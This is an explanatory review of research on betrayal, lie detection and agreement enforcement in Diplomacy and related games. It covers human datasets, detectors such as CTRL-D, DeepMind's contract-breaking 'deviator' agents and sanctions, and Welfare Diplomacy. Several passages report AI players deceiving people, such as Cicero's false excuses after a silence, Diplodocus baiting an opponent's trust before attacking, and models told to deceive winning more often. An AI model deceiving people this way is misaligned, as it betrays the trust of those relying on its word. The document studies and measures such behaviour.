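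In one exchange, Germany offered to support Austria's armies in a campaign against Turkey. Austria called this a perfect plan, added "thank you Bruder!", and then invaded Germany.

Older friendships were less likely to end, with a 35% chance for those that had lasted two seasons and 23% for those that had lasted ten or more. The researchers therefore matched each betrayal with a friendship that did not end in betrayal, of similar length and from a similar point in the game. They used only messages from before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating.

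Eventual betrayers wrote more positively than players in the matched friendships. They also talked less about the future than their victims did, using fewer words like "next" and "thereafter". The number of messages the two players sent each other was also less balanced. The result for positive tone is fairly strong (p = 0.001), but the result for talk of the future is weaker (p = 0.03) and could be due to chance, since the researchers tested about a dozen cues.

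Over the whole friendship, the future victim was slightly less polite than the betrayer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shortly before the attack, the betrayer became less polite and the victim more polite. Niculae and colleagues suggest that the betrayer's earlier politeness may have been part of the deception, or that rude requests from the victim may have made the alliance less attractive.

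A classifier using these cues could tell seasons in friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons in lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer. A second classifier, trained to pick out the season just before the last friendly act, did only slightly better than chance.

Niculae and colleagues say that their classifier outperformed the victims, who did no better than chance. But the victims' poor result follows from how they built the dataset. Every victim in it was still helping the betrayer shortly before the attack, and so had missed the signs. A player who saw the attack coming and attacked first would have counted as the betrayer.

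### Lies labeled by the people who told them

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied lies instead of betrayals. In 12 games, human players sent their messages through a chat bot, which forwarded each message only after the sender had marked it as true or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. A message that mixed truth and lies counted as a lie.

The players included both beginners and top-ranked competitors. They received at least $40 for finishing a game, and the player with the most successful lies received a $10 bonus. Even with this bonus, nobody marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

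The players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. In the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran with Cicero, people marked only 2.0% of their messages to each other as lies. Both figures are probably too low, because players don't always mark messages that experts would call deceptive.

A few lies had a large effect in one of the 12 games. Italy had become so strong that the other four surviving players teamed up against it. Italy told each of them that it would accept a five-way draw. They marked these messages as true, even though Italy had deceived several of them before. Italy then attacked and eliminated Austria.

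Peskov and colleagues trained several models on nine of the games and tested them on two others. The best one took in the message, the conversation before it, and the difference in supply centers between the two players. The test games had 207 lies that the recipient had also labeled:

| | Model caught it | Model missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient caught it | 10 | 32 |
| Recipient missed it | 28 | 137 |

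The recipients caught 42 lies (20%) and the model caught 38 (18%). Only 10 lies were caught by both, so together they caught 70. The model was better at catching lies that involved vague excuses, long apologies or promises of lasting alliances, while the recipients were better at catching false claims that they could check by asking another player, since the model had no access to the recipients' other conversations.

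Messages containing "honest", "sincerely" or "frankly" were more likely to be lies, and those containing "dude" or "man" were less likely to be. But most of the lies that fooled both the recipient and the model were fairly bland, such as a player saying they were thinking of attacking England and would appreciate support.

### Why high accuracy means little

Since 4.9% of messages are lies, a program that calls every message true is right 95.1% of the time and never catches a lie.

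A program that finds lies can easily have lower accuracy than one that flags nothing. Suppose it catches 80% of lies, far more than people do, and wrongly flags 10% of true messages. In 1,000 messages with 49 lies, it catches 39 lies and also flags 95 true messages. Its accuracy is about 90%, compared with about 95% for flagging nothing, and only 29% of the messages it flags are lies. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 4% of true messages.

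Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for lies and for true messages.

Recipients caught 42 of 207 lies, a recall of 20%. Their F1 score for lies was 0.225, which implies that roughly three quarters of their suspicions were wrong. Peskov and colleagues write that humans spot 93.9% of lies, which can't be right given these counts. That figure looks more like the share of all messages that recipients judged correctly, and most messages were true.

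Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) had the same problem with Avalon, a game in which some players have secret roles, in *Looking Into The Past*. In their data, 18% of messages were deceptive, so three older kinds of model scored 82% accuracy by calling every message true. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 38% when it saw only the message and 70% when it also saw the earlier conversation.

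The extra conversation mostly made Gemini call more messages true. Its balanced accuracy, which gives lies and true messages equal weight, rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%. Guessing would score 50%.

### Later attempts to read the messages

In Peskov and colleagues' test games, human recipients had a macro F1 of 0.58 at distinguishing lies from true messages, and the best model scored almost the same. Labeling every message true would score 0.48.

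Five years later, *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on the same dataset, a small gain. Its model has only 1,345 trainable parameters. It treats the marked lies as certain and the other messages as possible lies, which makes sense because players leave some deceptive messages unmarked.

General-purpose language models did not clearly do better, at least in 2023. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's models on 915 messages from one of the games. GPT-3 guessed which messages were lies and gave its reasons, then GPT-4 criticized and revised the guesses. The revised guesses had an F1 score for lies of about 0.30, compared with about 0.22 for GPT-4 without this feedback, 0.25 for the human recipients, and 0.32 for Peskov and colleagues' model.

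The comparison with people unfairly favors GPT-4, because the models were also given the orders that players submitted at the end of the turn. In one conversation, France told England that Russia was moving to Silesia. GPT-3 labeled this a lie because Russia had ordered its army to stay in Warsaw, which England could not have known when the message arrived.

### Is the offer too good to be true?

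A lie usually has a purpose, and in Diplomacy a program can estimate how much the lie would help the liar. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a detector that makes this estimate with Cicero's value function. Cicero itself had no separate lie detector.

CTRL-D looks for messages in which one player asks another to make a particular move. It translates each message into orders using abstract meaning representation (AMR), as in the group's earlier study of broken promises. It then compares what would happen if the two players followed the proposal with what would happen if they didn't.

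Let *i* be the recipient and *j* the proposer. The proposal asks *i* to play âᵢ and promises that *j* will play âⱼ. Without the proposal, *i* would have played aᵢ, which CTRL-D samples from Cicero's policy. If *j* is lying, *j* plays some other move aⱼ. With u standing for a player's expected score, CTRL-D calculates three numbers:

- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ). This is what the recipient gains by accepting, if the proposer is honest.
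- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ). This is what the recipient loses if they accept and the proposer breaks the promise.
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ). This is what the proposer gains when the recipient falls for it.

Suppose it is fall, France has an army in Paris, and England has one in Gascony. England suggests that France move its army to Burgundy, which is empty, and promises to keep the English army where it is. France had been planning to stay in Paris. With invented values, the possible outcomes might be:

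| France's army | England's army | Value to France | Value to England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goes to Burgundy | stays in Gascony | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| stays in Paris | stays in Gascony | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| goes to Burgundy | attacks Paris | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| stays in Paris | attacks Paris | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The bait is 0.20 − 0.17 = 0.03, so France has a reason to accept. The switch is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09, because France loses Paris if England is lying. The edge is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07, because England can take Paris only if the French army leaves. If the English army were in Edinburgh instead, it couldn't reach Paris, so the switch and the edge would be close to zero.

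CTRL-D has no fixed threshold for these numbers. It feeds them into a small neural network together with a numerical representation of the message's text, and the network decides whether to flag the message. The researchers trained it on fewer than 2,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, then tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
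| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected orders | 96% | 30% |
| Peskov and colleagues' model | 26% | 17% |
| Llama, asked whether the message is deceptive | 10% | 55% |
| Llama, asked to compare the message with predicted orders | 15% | 7% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, and missed the other 61 lies. The researchers had wanted high recall, so that players would get a warning whenever they might be facing a lie, but the detector had high precision and low recall instead.

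Llama 3.1 8B, the language model in the comparison, received the board, the message and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. When asked directly, it called 46% of messages deceptive. Only 10% of the messages it flagged were deceptive, hardly better than the 8% that flagging at random would give in this sample. It tended to treat any difference between a message and Cicero's predicted orders as evidence of a lie, although players often have several reasonable moves. But it is a small model from 2024, so these results don't show how well the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

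Lies made up 8% of the test sample, compared with the usual 4.9%. At the usual rate, if recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 92% for CTRL-D and about 6% for Llama. The CTRL-D figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

The researchers also tried CTRL-D on a much larger collection of games from Meta, where it flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers agreed with 73% of these flags, compared with 28% of those from Llama's comparison of orders. This test is probably a better guide to how CTRL-D would do in new games. However, the reviewers judged deception by comparing proposals with the sender's final orders, so they may have counted some broken promises as deception even though the sender was sincere when making them.

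### What words miss, and what incentives miss

CTRL-D can use incentives only when a message proposes specific moves, and most lies don't propose any. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies by keywords and found that 286 contained words such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". The rest included false excuses, such as claiming to be busy, and empty declarations of friendship. Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could turn into orders.

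Even when a proposal is clear, incentives can't show what a player has decided to do. In the example with Paris, an honest England would produce the same bait, switch and edge as a dishonest one. CTRL-D's one false alarm was a case like this. Germany encouraged Russia to attack Galicia and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet busy defending Sweden against England. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its promise.

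A player might pass up a betrayal like this to keep an ally's trust, which Cicero's value function doesn't measure.

*Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared incentives alone with incentives plus conversation. A program found 11,008 agreements in 140 human games, and players kept 8,344 of them (76%). These counts are rough, since only 63% of the agreements the program found in a test sample were real. Still, broken agreements seem to be common even though few messages are marked as lies, perhaps partly because people change their minds.

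For 7,434 of the agreements, the researchers listed other orders the same units could have received and ranked all the options. An agreement scored 1 if it came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. When they ranked the options by Cicero's value estimates alone, kept agreements averaged 0.36 and broken ones 0.37, so the estimates didn't distinguish the two groups.

They then added an estimate of how likely the partner was to keep the agreement. It came from Cicero's intent model, which predicts moves from a conversation. Kept agreements now averaged 0.74 and broken ones 0.26. This large difference suggests that conversations contain a lot of information about which agreements will hold. It may be inflated, because the 140 games came from the website that supplied Meta's training data, and the intent model may have been trained on some of them.

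Messages are least useful for detecting a betrayal when the player planning it keeps writing as usual. Austria's thanks to Germany would have been just as natural from a loyal ally. *PU-Lie* and the other models that rely mainly on text can detect such a message only if it differs from an honest one, and it may not.

Lies by AI players may be no easier to detect. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied language models playing Among Us, a game of hidden roles. When models deceived others, they mostly kept giving instructions and discussing tasks, as they did at other times, rather than switching to denials or justifications.

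Researchers can look at more than an AI player's messages. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each language model must write a private summary after negotiating, listing the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. A private note that the model won't give support it promised is much better evidence of a lie than its tone or its incentives. But the model writes the note after the talks, so it may have meant the promise when it made it.

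## What keeps an agreement standing when either side can break it?

Even a player who knows an ally's intentions can't be sure the ally will keep its word, because the ally may find a better move before the orders are due. An agreement is likely to last only if each side expects to be worse off by breaking it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies when that is the case. Its agents, built at DeepMind, sign formal contracts and never write messages in ordinary language, so the study can examine whether agents do what they agreed to do without the effects of persuasion, vague wording or excuses.

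### Contracts in place of conversation

The agents started as Anthony and colleagues' no-press programs, which learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues froze the programs' neural networks and added a negotiation stage before each move. A contract restricts two players' orders for the next turn only, so a lasting alliance is a series of one-turn contracts.

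Mutual Proposal, one of the two protocols tested, allows only one contract, peace, which takes effect if both players propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold one of the other's supply centers, or help anyone else do so. An agent can make peace with several players at once.

Under Propose-Choose, a contract lists the exact orders for every unit of both players. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the other players, then picks one from those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so if an agent proposes greedy terms, the other player will probably pick a contract with someone else.

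An agent decides whether to propose a peace contract by simulating the next turn many times, both with the contract and without it. In the simulations with the contract, the two partners choose only among orders that respect it. A value network estimates the agent's chance of winning from each resulting position, and the agent proposes peace if its average chance is higher with the contract.

Propose-Choose allows far too many contracts to check them all. The agents sample promising orders for both sides and rank the combinations by the Nash bargaining score, which is the product of what the two players gain compared with having no deal:

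score = (d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the players' chances of winning under the contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. Suppose England and France would each have a 15% chance without a deal. One contract would give England 21% and France 16%, and another would give each of them 18%. The first has the larger total gain, but multiplying the players' gains in percentage points gives it a score of 6 × 1 = 6, while the second scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agents therefore prefer the second, which France is more likely to accept.

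If France turns England down, it may make a deal with Germany instead. The agents therefore simulate the bargaining between the other pairs too, and use the results to adjust the no-deal values. This lets a player with other good offers hold out for better terms.

### The value of a binding contract

In the first experiments, agents had to keep their contracts. Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones that had the same networks, and ran 10,000 games for each mix. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Because the agents differed only in whether they negotiated, these results are much cleaner evidence that negotiating helps than anything from Cicero's games against people.

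The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, so the highest ratios presumably come from games with six negotiators and one silent agent. If so, each negotiator won about 15.6% of games under Propose-Choose, slightly above the equal share of 14.3%, while the silent agent won about 6.3%.

### Agents that break contracts

Real Diplomacy has no binding contracts, so the researchers next added agents that could break their agreements. These "deviators" negotiate exactly as the honest agents do and differ only in how they choose their orders.

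A Simple Deviator signs a contract and then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing, ignoring that its partner's orders are now easier to predict. A Conditional Deviator takes advantage of this. It assumes its partner will keep the contract, looks for its own best orders on that assumption, and breaks the contract whenever those orders seem even slightly better than the best ones the contract allows. It decides this only after signing, much as Cicero could drop a plan after describing it, so it isn't necessarily lying when it signs.

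Both kinds of deviator won clearly more often than the honest agents, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. This is unsurprising because the honest agents never reacted to broken contracts, so an agent could break one in the spring and sign a new one with the same victim in the fall.

### Agents that respond

Kramár and colleagues then tested two kinds of honest agent that do react. A Binary Negotiator makes no more contracts with a player who has broken one with it. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to hurt the offender. Instead of maximizing its own chance of winning, Vᵢ, it maximizes

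Vᵢ − α · Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the offender's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about lowering it. The researchers used α = 1, so a Sanctioning Agent will give up one percentage point of its own chances to take more than one point from the offender. Both kinds of agent keep this up until the end of the game, and neither ever breaks a contract itself.

Finally, the researchers built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it acts like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, each in over 40,000 games, and kept the thresholds that worked best against six Sanctioning Agents.

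| Pairing | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Negotiators and silent agents, contracts binding | Negotiators win up to 1.56 times as often (Mutual Proposal) or 2.49 times (Propose-Choose) |
| Conditional Deviators and honest agents that never react | Deviators win two to three times as often |
| Conditional Deviators and Binary Negotiators | Deviators lose most or all of their advantage, but may still win more often if Binary Negotiators are few |
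| Conditional Deviators and Sanctioning Agents | Deviators win much less often when most players are Sanctioning Agents |
| One Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents | Deviator wins 1.7% more often (Mutual Proposal) or 1.0% more often (Propose-Choose) |

An advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games, compared with just under 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent. Over 40,000 games, chance alone could easily shift the ratio between these win rates by a percentage point. The researchers also picked the best of many settings, so the true advantage may be close to zero.

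The Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under the Mutual Proposal protocol and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) presents this as evidence that sanctions encourage honesty. The result supports that claim, but the percentage also depends on how many contracts an agent signs in a long game. An agent that kept hundreds of minor contracts and broke the one that decided the game would score just as well.

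When the Learned Deviator broke a contract, it usually did so late in the game, on average at turn 82, in games that lasted an average of 101 turns (93 and 110 under Propose-Choose). It won about 53% of those games. The betrayals can't explain all of these wins, because the agent waited until no one could retaliate, and a player in that position is often already winning.

An agent can also attack an ally without breaking a contract. It can keep the peace in spring while it moves its units to the border, then attack in fall after declining to renew the contract. The ally would notice that there was no new contract, but the Sanctioning Agents react only to breaches. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game for language models, has the same loophole. A ceasefire blocks ordinary attacks for three turns, but both sides may use the time to get into position.

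### When keeping a promise pays

A self-interested player should keep a promise if breaking it would gain less now than it would lose through later punishment. As a formula, the condition is

g < c · δ / (1 − δ)

where g is the extra gain from breaking the promise this turn, c is the loss on each later turn, and δ is the chance, after each turn, that the game goes on for another. The fraction δ / (1 − δ) is the expected number of later turns.

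In the earlier example, England and France each gain one center per turn if both keep their promises, and a player who breaks its promise while the other keeps it gains two. Breaking the promise therefore gains England one extra center, so g = 1. If France responds by ending the cooperation, as a Binary Negotiator would, England loses the center it would have gained on every later turn, so c = 1. If France also takes a center from England each turn, as a Sanctioning Agent might, c = 2. With δ = 0.8, England can expect four more turns, so it would lose four centers in the first case and eight in the second. Either threat is easily enough to deter England from breaking its promise to gain one center.

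The threats fail near the end of the game. If δ is 0.2, England can expect only a quarter of a turn more, and even under the harsher punishment it loses just half a center on average. A betrayal can also end the game, since a player with 17 centers wins by taking one more from an ally, and nobody can punish it afterward.

Agreements are harder to sustain when the game has a fixed final turn. Nobody can punish a player for breaking a promise on that turn, so in this example both players will break their promises then. But if they expect that, neither has anything to lose by breaking a promise one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to the first. Cicero's league games had a fixed final turn. People don't usually reason that far back, but they know that a promise for the last turn is worth little.

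A nearly eliminated victim can't do much either. Suppose France is down to one army, so England would lose only 0.2 centers per turn from losing France's friendship and facing its revenge. Over four turns, England would lose 0.8 centers, less than the one it gains by betraying France.

The Learned Deviator measures the risk of retaliation by estimating the strength of its strongest contract partner. The measure also accounts for cases where that partner is far stronger than the remaining players. Such a partner would probably try to defeat the deviator anyway, so provoking it changes little.

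A player also gains more from betraying an ally who trusts them, because a trusting ally leaves more undefended. In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes a no-press game he played as Austria against Diplodocus, which played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers, then repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones where this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

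The last problem is that punishing a betrayal also hurts the punisher. Suppose France can cut England's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but only by lowering its own by 2. A Sanctioning Agent would do it, because England would lose more than France. A player who cared only about winning would have no reason to, unless it expected to gain from a reputation for revenge. If England thinks France will act in its own interest, England can safely break its promise.

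When many players break contracts, punishing them does more damage to a Sanctioning Agent's own position, and the agent may do better by giving up sanctions. It may also gain by occasionally breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium. They programmed these agents to punish, and their experiments don't show that self-interested agents would learn to do so.

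### What seven players change

With seven players, a betrayed ally doesn't have to punish the betrayer alone. The other five also see the orders, and together they could punish almost any betrayal enough to make the betrayer regret it. But in the example, France loses 2 points by punishing England, which loses 5, so the other five players gain 7 points between them, or 1.4 each on average, without doing anything. Each of the five therefore wants England to be punished but would rather another player did it.

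Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, call players who cooperate but leave punishment to others "second-order free riders". One remedy is to punish them too, but then someone has to track who failed to punish whom.

In the DeepMind experiments, a Sanctioning Agent acts only against players who broke a contract with it, so the experiments don't test punishment by third parties. Under Propose-Choose, an agent has at most one contract per turn, so a betrayal makes one enemy at a time. Sanctions might work much better than they did here if bystanders joined in, but bystanders might instead profit from the fight.

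*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a much simpler game to show that reliable agreements also aren't good for everybody. Three players each start with five chips of their own color. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie for first share the prize. If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third of the prize. If two players swap chips, they get half each and the other player gets nothing.

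In a game with three players, two can shut out the third by swapping chips, but each of them would do even better by accepting chips and giving none back. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up throwing all their chips away. When two of the three could sign binding contracts, they learned to swap chips and shut out the third.

Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that an agent could break if it took a penalty. These also led to alliances, though with less swapping. At first, agents that signed contracts at random mostly got penalized, so they would have learned never to sign any. The researchers had to push the agents to continue offering contracts during training until they discovered that they could honor them.

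In both this game and standard Diplomacy, two allies' gains from trusting each other come at the other players' expense. A third player may therefore have reason to make them distrust each other. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, by contrast, a peace backed by the threat of punishment can benefit all seven players.

### Reputation, and what anonymity removes

A Sanctioning Agent punishes a betrayer only until the game ends. If the same players met again and remembered the earlier game, they could punish a betrayal made on its last turn. Kramár and colleagues suggest repeated games and reputation systems as ways to keep agents from gradually becoming less cooperative.

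Cicero's league had little of either, because the site hid usernames during games. A player there has to judge promises by what has happened in the current game, and almost nothing has happened in the first year.

Anonymity also hides how a player responds to betrayal. In *On the Diplomacy AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this helped Cicero. After an ally betrayed it, Cicero could keep playing for its own best result instead of taking revenge. If its opponents had known this, they would have had less to fear from betraying it.

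The victim must also recognize a breach before punishing it. This is easy with formal contracts, because a program can compare them with the orders. In conversation, a player can avoid making a promise or explain a breach away.

Zijlstra reports that when Cicero had decided to attack a player, or do something else that player would dislike, it often stopped writing to them because its filter rejected every honest message as bad for its plan. On the next turn, it often apologized, saying that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. This was false, although Cicero had probably just learned what people write after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, and players often kept cooperating unless Cicero used it on them several times. Because usernames were hidden, Cicero could use the excuse again in each new game without being recognized.

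### Later tests

Diplomacy programs were making binding agreements before the DeepMind study. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a program written for a competition in which all the entrants used the same tactical module and could not break their deals. Such a competition measures skill at bargaining, but not whether an agent can be trusted.

Nobody seems to have published the obvious follow-up experiment, in which the same agents play many games of Diplomacy, remember each other, and have their broken promises counted. The closest is Chan's *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), in which seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 played a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. Each copy wrote down lessons after a game and received up to eight of them in later games. Chan varied the instructions given to one player, for example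 by having it consult Tarot cards or the I Ching before each move.

Different states tended to win under different instructions, and Chan attributes this partly to the accumulated memories. But each set of instructions had only one series of 10 or 11 games with a shared memory, so an accident in an early game could have shaped the rest. The study also compares winners rather than how often players kept their promises, so it doesn't show whether memory makes agents more trustworthy.

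Evidence on reputation from other games is mixed. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) had language models play repeated games of Avalon, in which secret roles change from game to game. The models formed opinions of each other that lasted between games, but then began to warn each other not to rely on those opinions, because a player who was honest last time might now have a role that rewards lying. In Diplomacy, every player has the same reason to lie in every game, so a good record should be more informative. A good record also lets a player gain more from a betrayal, because other players leave more undefended against someone who has one.

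*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-player conquest game in which, as in Diplomacy, only the other players' reactions enforce a deal. People kept 65% of their agreements, a mixed group of language models kept 70%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 78%. The difference between people and the mixed group could easily be chance. Telling the models to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22% to 33%, so the risk of retaliation evidently didn't make honesty the most successful strategy. But telling them to bargain harder raised it to 31%, so deception itself may have added little.

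Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways to support cooperation among six language models from 2024 and 2025. Their games were simple ones, such as the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where 0% is the payoff if everybody defects and 100% the payoff if everybody cooperates, the models averaged:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| A single game | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
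| A new partner each round, with a record of the partner's recent actions | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| A mediator that can play on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Binding contracts for payments between players | 80% |

The models cooperated less when they had the longer record. In theory, it should have helped, because it shows whether a player defected out of greed or to punish somebody. With changing partners, the models even cooperated less with players who had just cooperated than with players who had no record at all.

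Repeated play with the same partner worked much better, and it needs no outside enforcement. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted toward the best-scoring models, repeated play reached 99%, about as high as binding contracts.

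## How does Welfare Diplomacy reward peace?

In standard Diplomacy, peace between two players usually hurts the other five. Welfare Diplomacy changes the scoring so that all seven can gain from peace. Every year, players earn one point for each supply center they hold beyond the number of units they have on the board. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues designed the variant in *Welfare Diplomacy* because they wanted a better test of how well AI systems cooperate.

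### Why standard Diplomacy is a poor test of cooperation

Mukobi and colleagues set three criteria for such a test. The first is that all players can do better by working together, and that it is rational for each to do so. One way to make this precise is to require that some Nash equilibria are better than others for at least one player and worse for nobody. Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum, so it can't meet this requirement, and the players' total score can't measure cooperation.

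The second criterion is that skilled play should depend more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or ganging up on others. A program that gets better at standard Diplomacy may mostly be getting better at deceiving or excluding other players.

Finally, players should disagree about which good outcome to choose, and should risk a bad one if they can't agree. In standard Diplomacy, two allies can face this problem when they divide a neighbor's centers, but the seven players as a group can't, because no outcome is worse for all of them than another.

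### Three rule changes

Welfare Diplomacy loosens the standard game's link between units and supply centers. Each winter, players may either disband as many units as they like or build units up to their number of centers, but not both. They then receive Welfare Points equal to their centers minus their units. A player with five centers earns three points that year if they have two units, and none if they have five.

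The other two changes are that play stops after a fixed number of years, even if somebody holds 18 centers, and that each player's goal is to collect as many points as possible. There is no winner, so a player with 30 points has no reason to care whether a neighbor has 20 or 40. Players keep their points even if they later lose all their centers.

Once every center has an owner, the seven players together earn 34 points a year, minus one for each unit on the board. Capturing a center moves a point per year from one player to another, but disbanding a unit adds a point per year to the total, which makes the game general-sum.

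But a player with no units is an easy target. Suppose France has five centers and disbands all its units in the first winter of a ten-year game, while Germany keeps one army within reach of Paris. Germany gives up a point in 1901 by keeping that army. In 1902 the army takes Paris, and Germany disbands it that winter. Paris earns Germany a point in each of the nine winters from 1902 to 1910. If nobody responds, Germany gains eight points overall and France loses nine. France can build a new army elsewhere, but only in winter, after it has lost Paris.

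### Why not simply reward centers?

Mukobi and colleagues considered several other scoring rules. WebDiplomacy uses two of them, sum-of-squares and an equal split among the survivors of a draw, but the game is still zero-sum under both.

A more promising alternative was to end the game after a fixed number of turns and score each player by, for example, the square root of their number of centers. A player with five centers would gain about 0.21 by taking one more and lose about 0.24 by losing one, so a war with even odds of either would lower their expected score. Players would probably take the neutral centers and then stay put.

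If everyone sat still with a full army, the game would be peaceful but wouldn't require much cooperation. In Welfare Diplomacy, players who want the full benefit of peace have to give up the units that protect them. They therefore need a plan for disarming that doesn't tempt anyone to keep an army and attack the rest.

### Disarming together on a toy board

Mukobi and colleagues analyzed a much simpler board to show that such plans can be stable. Each player starts with one unit in a single home center. That center borders only one other province, a neutral center, and all the neutral centers border each other. With six players, the board has 12 provinces, all supply centers.

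The game lasts T years, and the players follow a plan that depends on a number k:

1. Every player moves into the neutral center next to home on the first turn.
2. Nobody does anything else until year k.
3. In the winter of year k, everyone disbands their unit, and the board stays empty for the rest of the game.
4. If one player departs from the plan, the others take that player's centers, so that the departure doesn't pay.

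Before disarming, each player has two centers and one unit and earns one point a year. From year k onward, each earns two. The total is

(k − 1) × 1 + (T − k + 1) × 2 = 2T − k + 1

In a ten-year game, this gives each player 20 points if everyone disarms in the first winter, 16 if they disarm in the fifth, and 11 if they wait until the tenth. Each player loses a point for every year of delay. Disarming in the first winter is also Pareto-efficient, because the players together then earn a point for every center on the board every year.

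Players who wait until the last winter still earn one point in each earlier year, because they have two centers and one unit. The paper's main text wrongly states that they can collect points only in the last year, but the proof in the appendix counts the earlier points correctly, for a total of 11. The main text would be right if each player had built a second unit in the first winter, as players of standard Diplomacy normally would. They would then earn nothing for nine years and two points in the tenth.

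Theorem 1 in the paper states that, with six or more players, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every k from 1 to T except T − 2.

### Why cheating doesn't pay, with one exception

While every player still has a unit, a lone attacker can't take anything, because each neutral center has a unit in it, each home center lies behind one, and an attack of 1 against 1 fails. The only tempting departure is to disarm early, which earns a player one extra point that winter. But the next year, two of the others can take both of that player's centers. One enters the empty neutral center in spring and the home center in fall, while the other moves into the neutral center behind it. The player who disarmed early then earns nothing for the rest of the game.

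A player who keeps an army after the others have disarmed is a danger to them. The most profitable way to cheat is to keep the unit in year k and also build a second one. The cheat then has two centers and two units, and earns nothing that year. The following year, each unit can take an undefended center, which gives the cheat four centers. If it then disbands one unit, it earns three points. The others have started to rebuild by now, but in some positions the cheat can still hold four centers at the end of the next fall, disband its last unit and earn four points. The year after that, the others take all four of its centers.

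| | Year k | Year k + 1 | Year k + 2 | Year k + 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points for a player who keeps to the plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Points for the cheat | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Cheat's total compared with keeping to the plan | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The cheat is ahead only at the end of year k + 2, so cheating is worthwhile if the game ends then (k = T − 2). In a ten-year game, this happens if everyone agrees to disarm in year 8. Players who keep to the plan finish with 13 points, and a single cheat can finish with 14.

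If the players disarm a year earlier, in year 7, the others have time to take back what they lost. If they disarm a year later, in year 9, the cheat has only one year to capture centers. At best, it takes two centers and disbands both units at once, which earns it 0 + 4 points instead of 2 + 2, the same total.

The break-even result matters because a fixed final turn usually makes promises hard to keep. Here, a player who wants to attack in the last year must give up one point per unit the winter before to have an army. Each unit can capture at most one center, worth one point, so the attack brings no net gain even if nobody punishes it. With two years left, a captured center can score twice, so the players need punishment to deter an attack, but it comes too late.

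A player could also disarm with everyone else and rebuild later. This is less dangerous because a new unit starts from its home center and can't reach another player's home center within a year. Mukobi and colleagues show that rebuilding never benefits the player, even with two years left.

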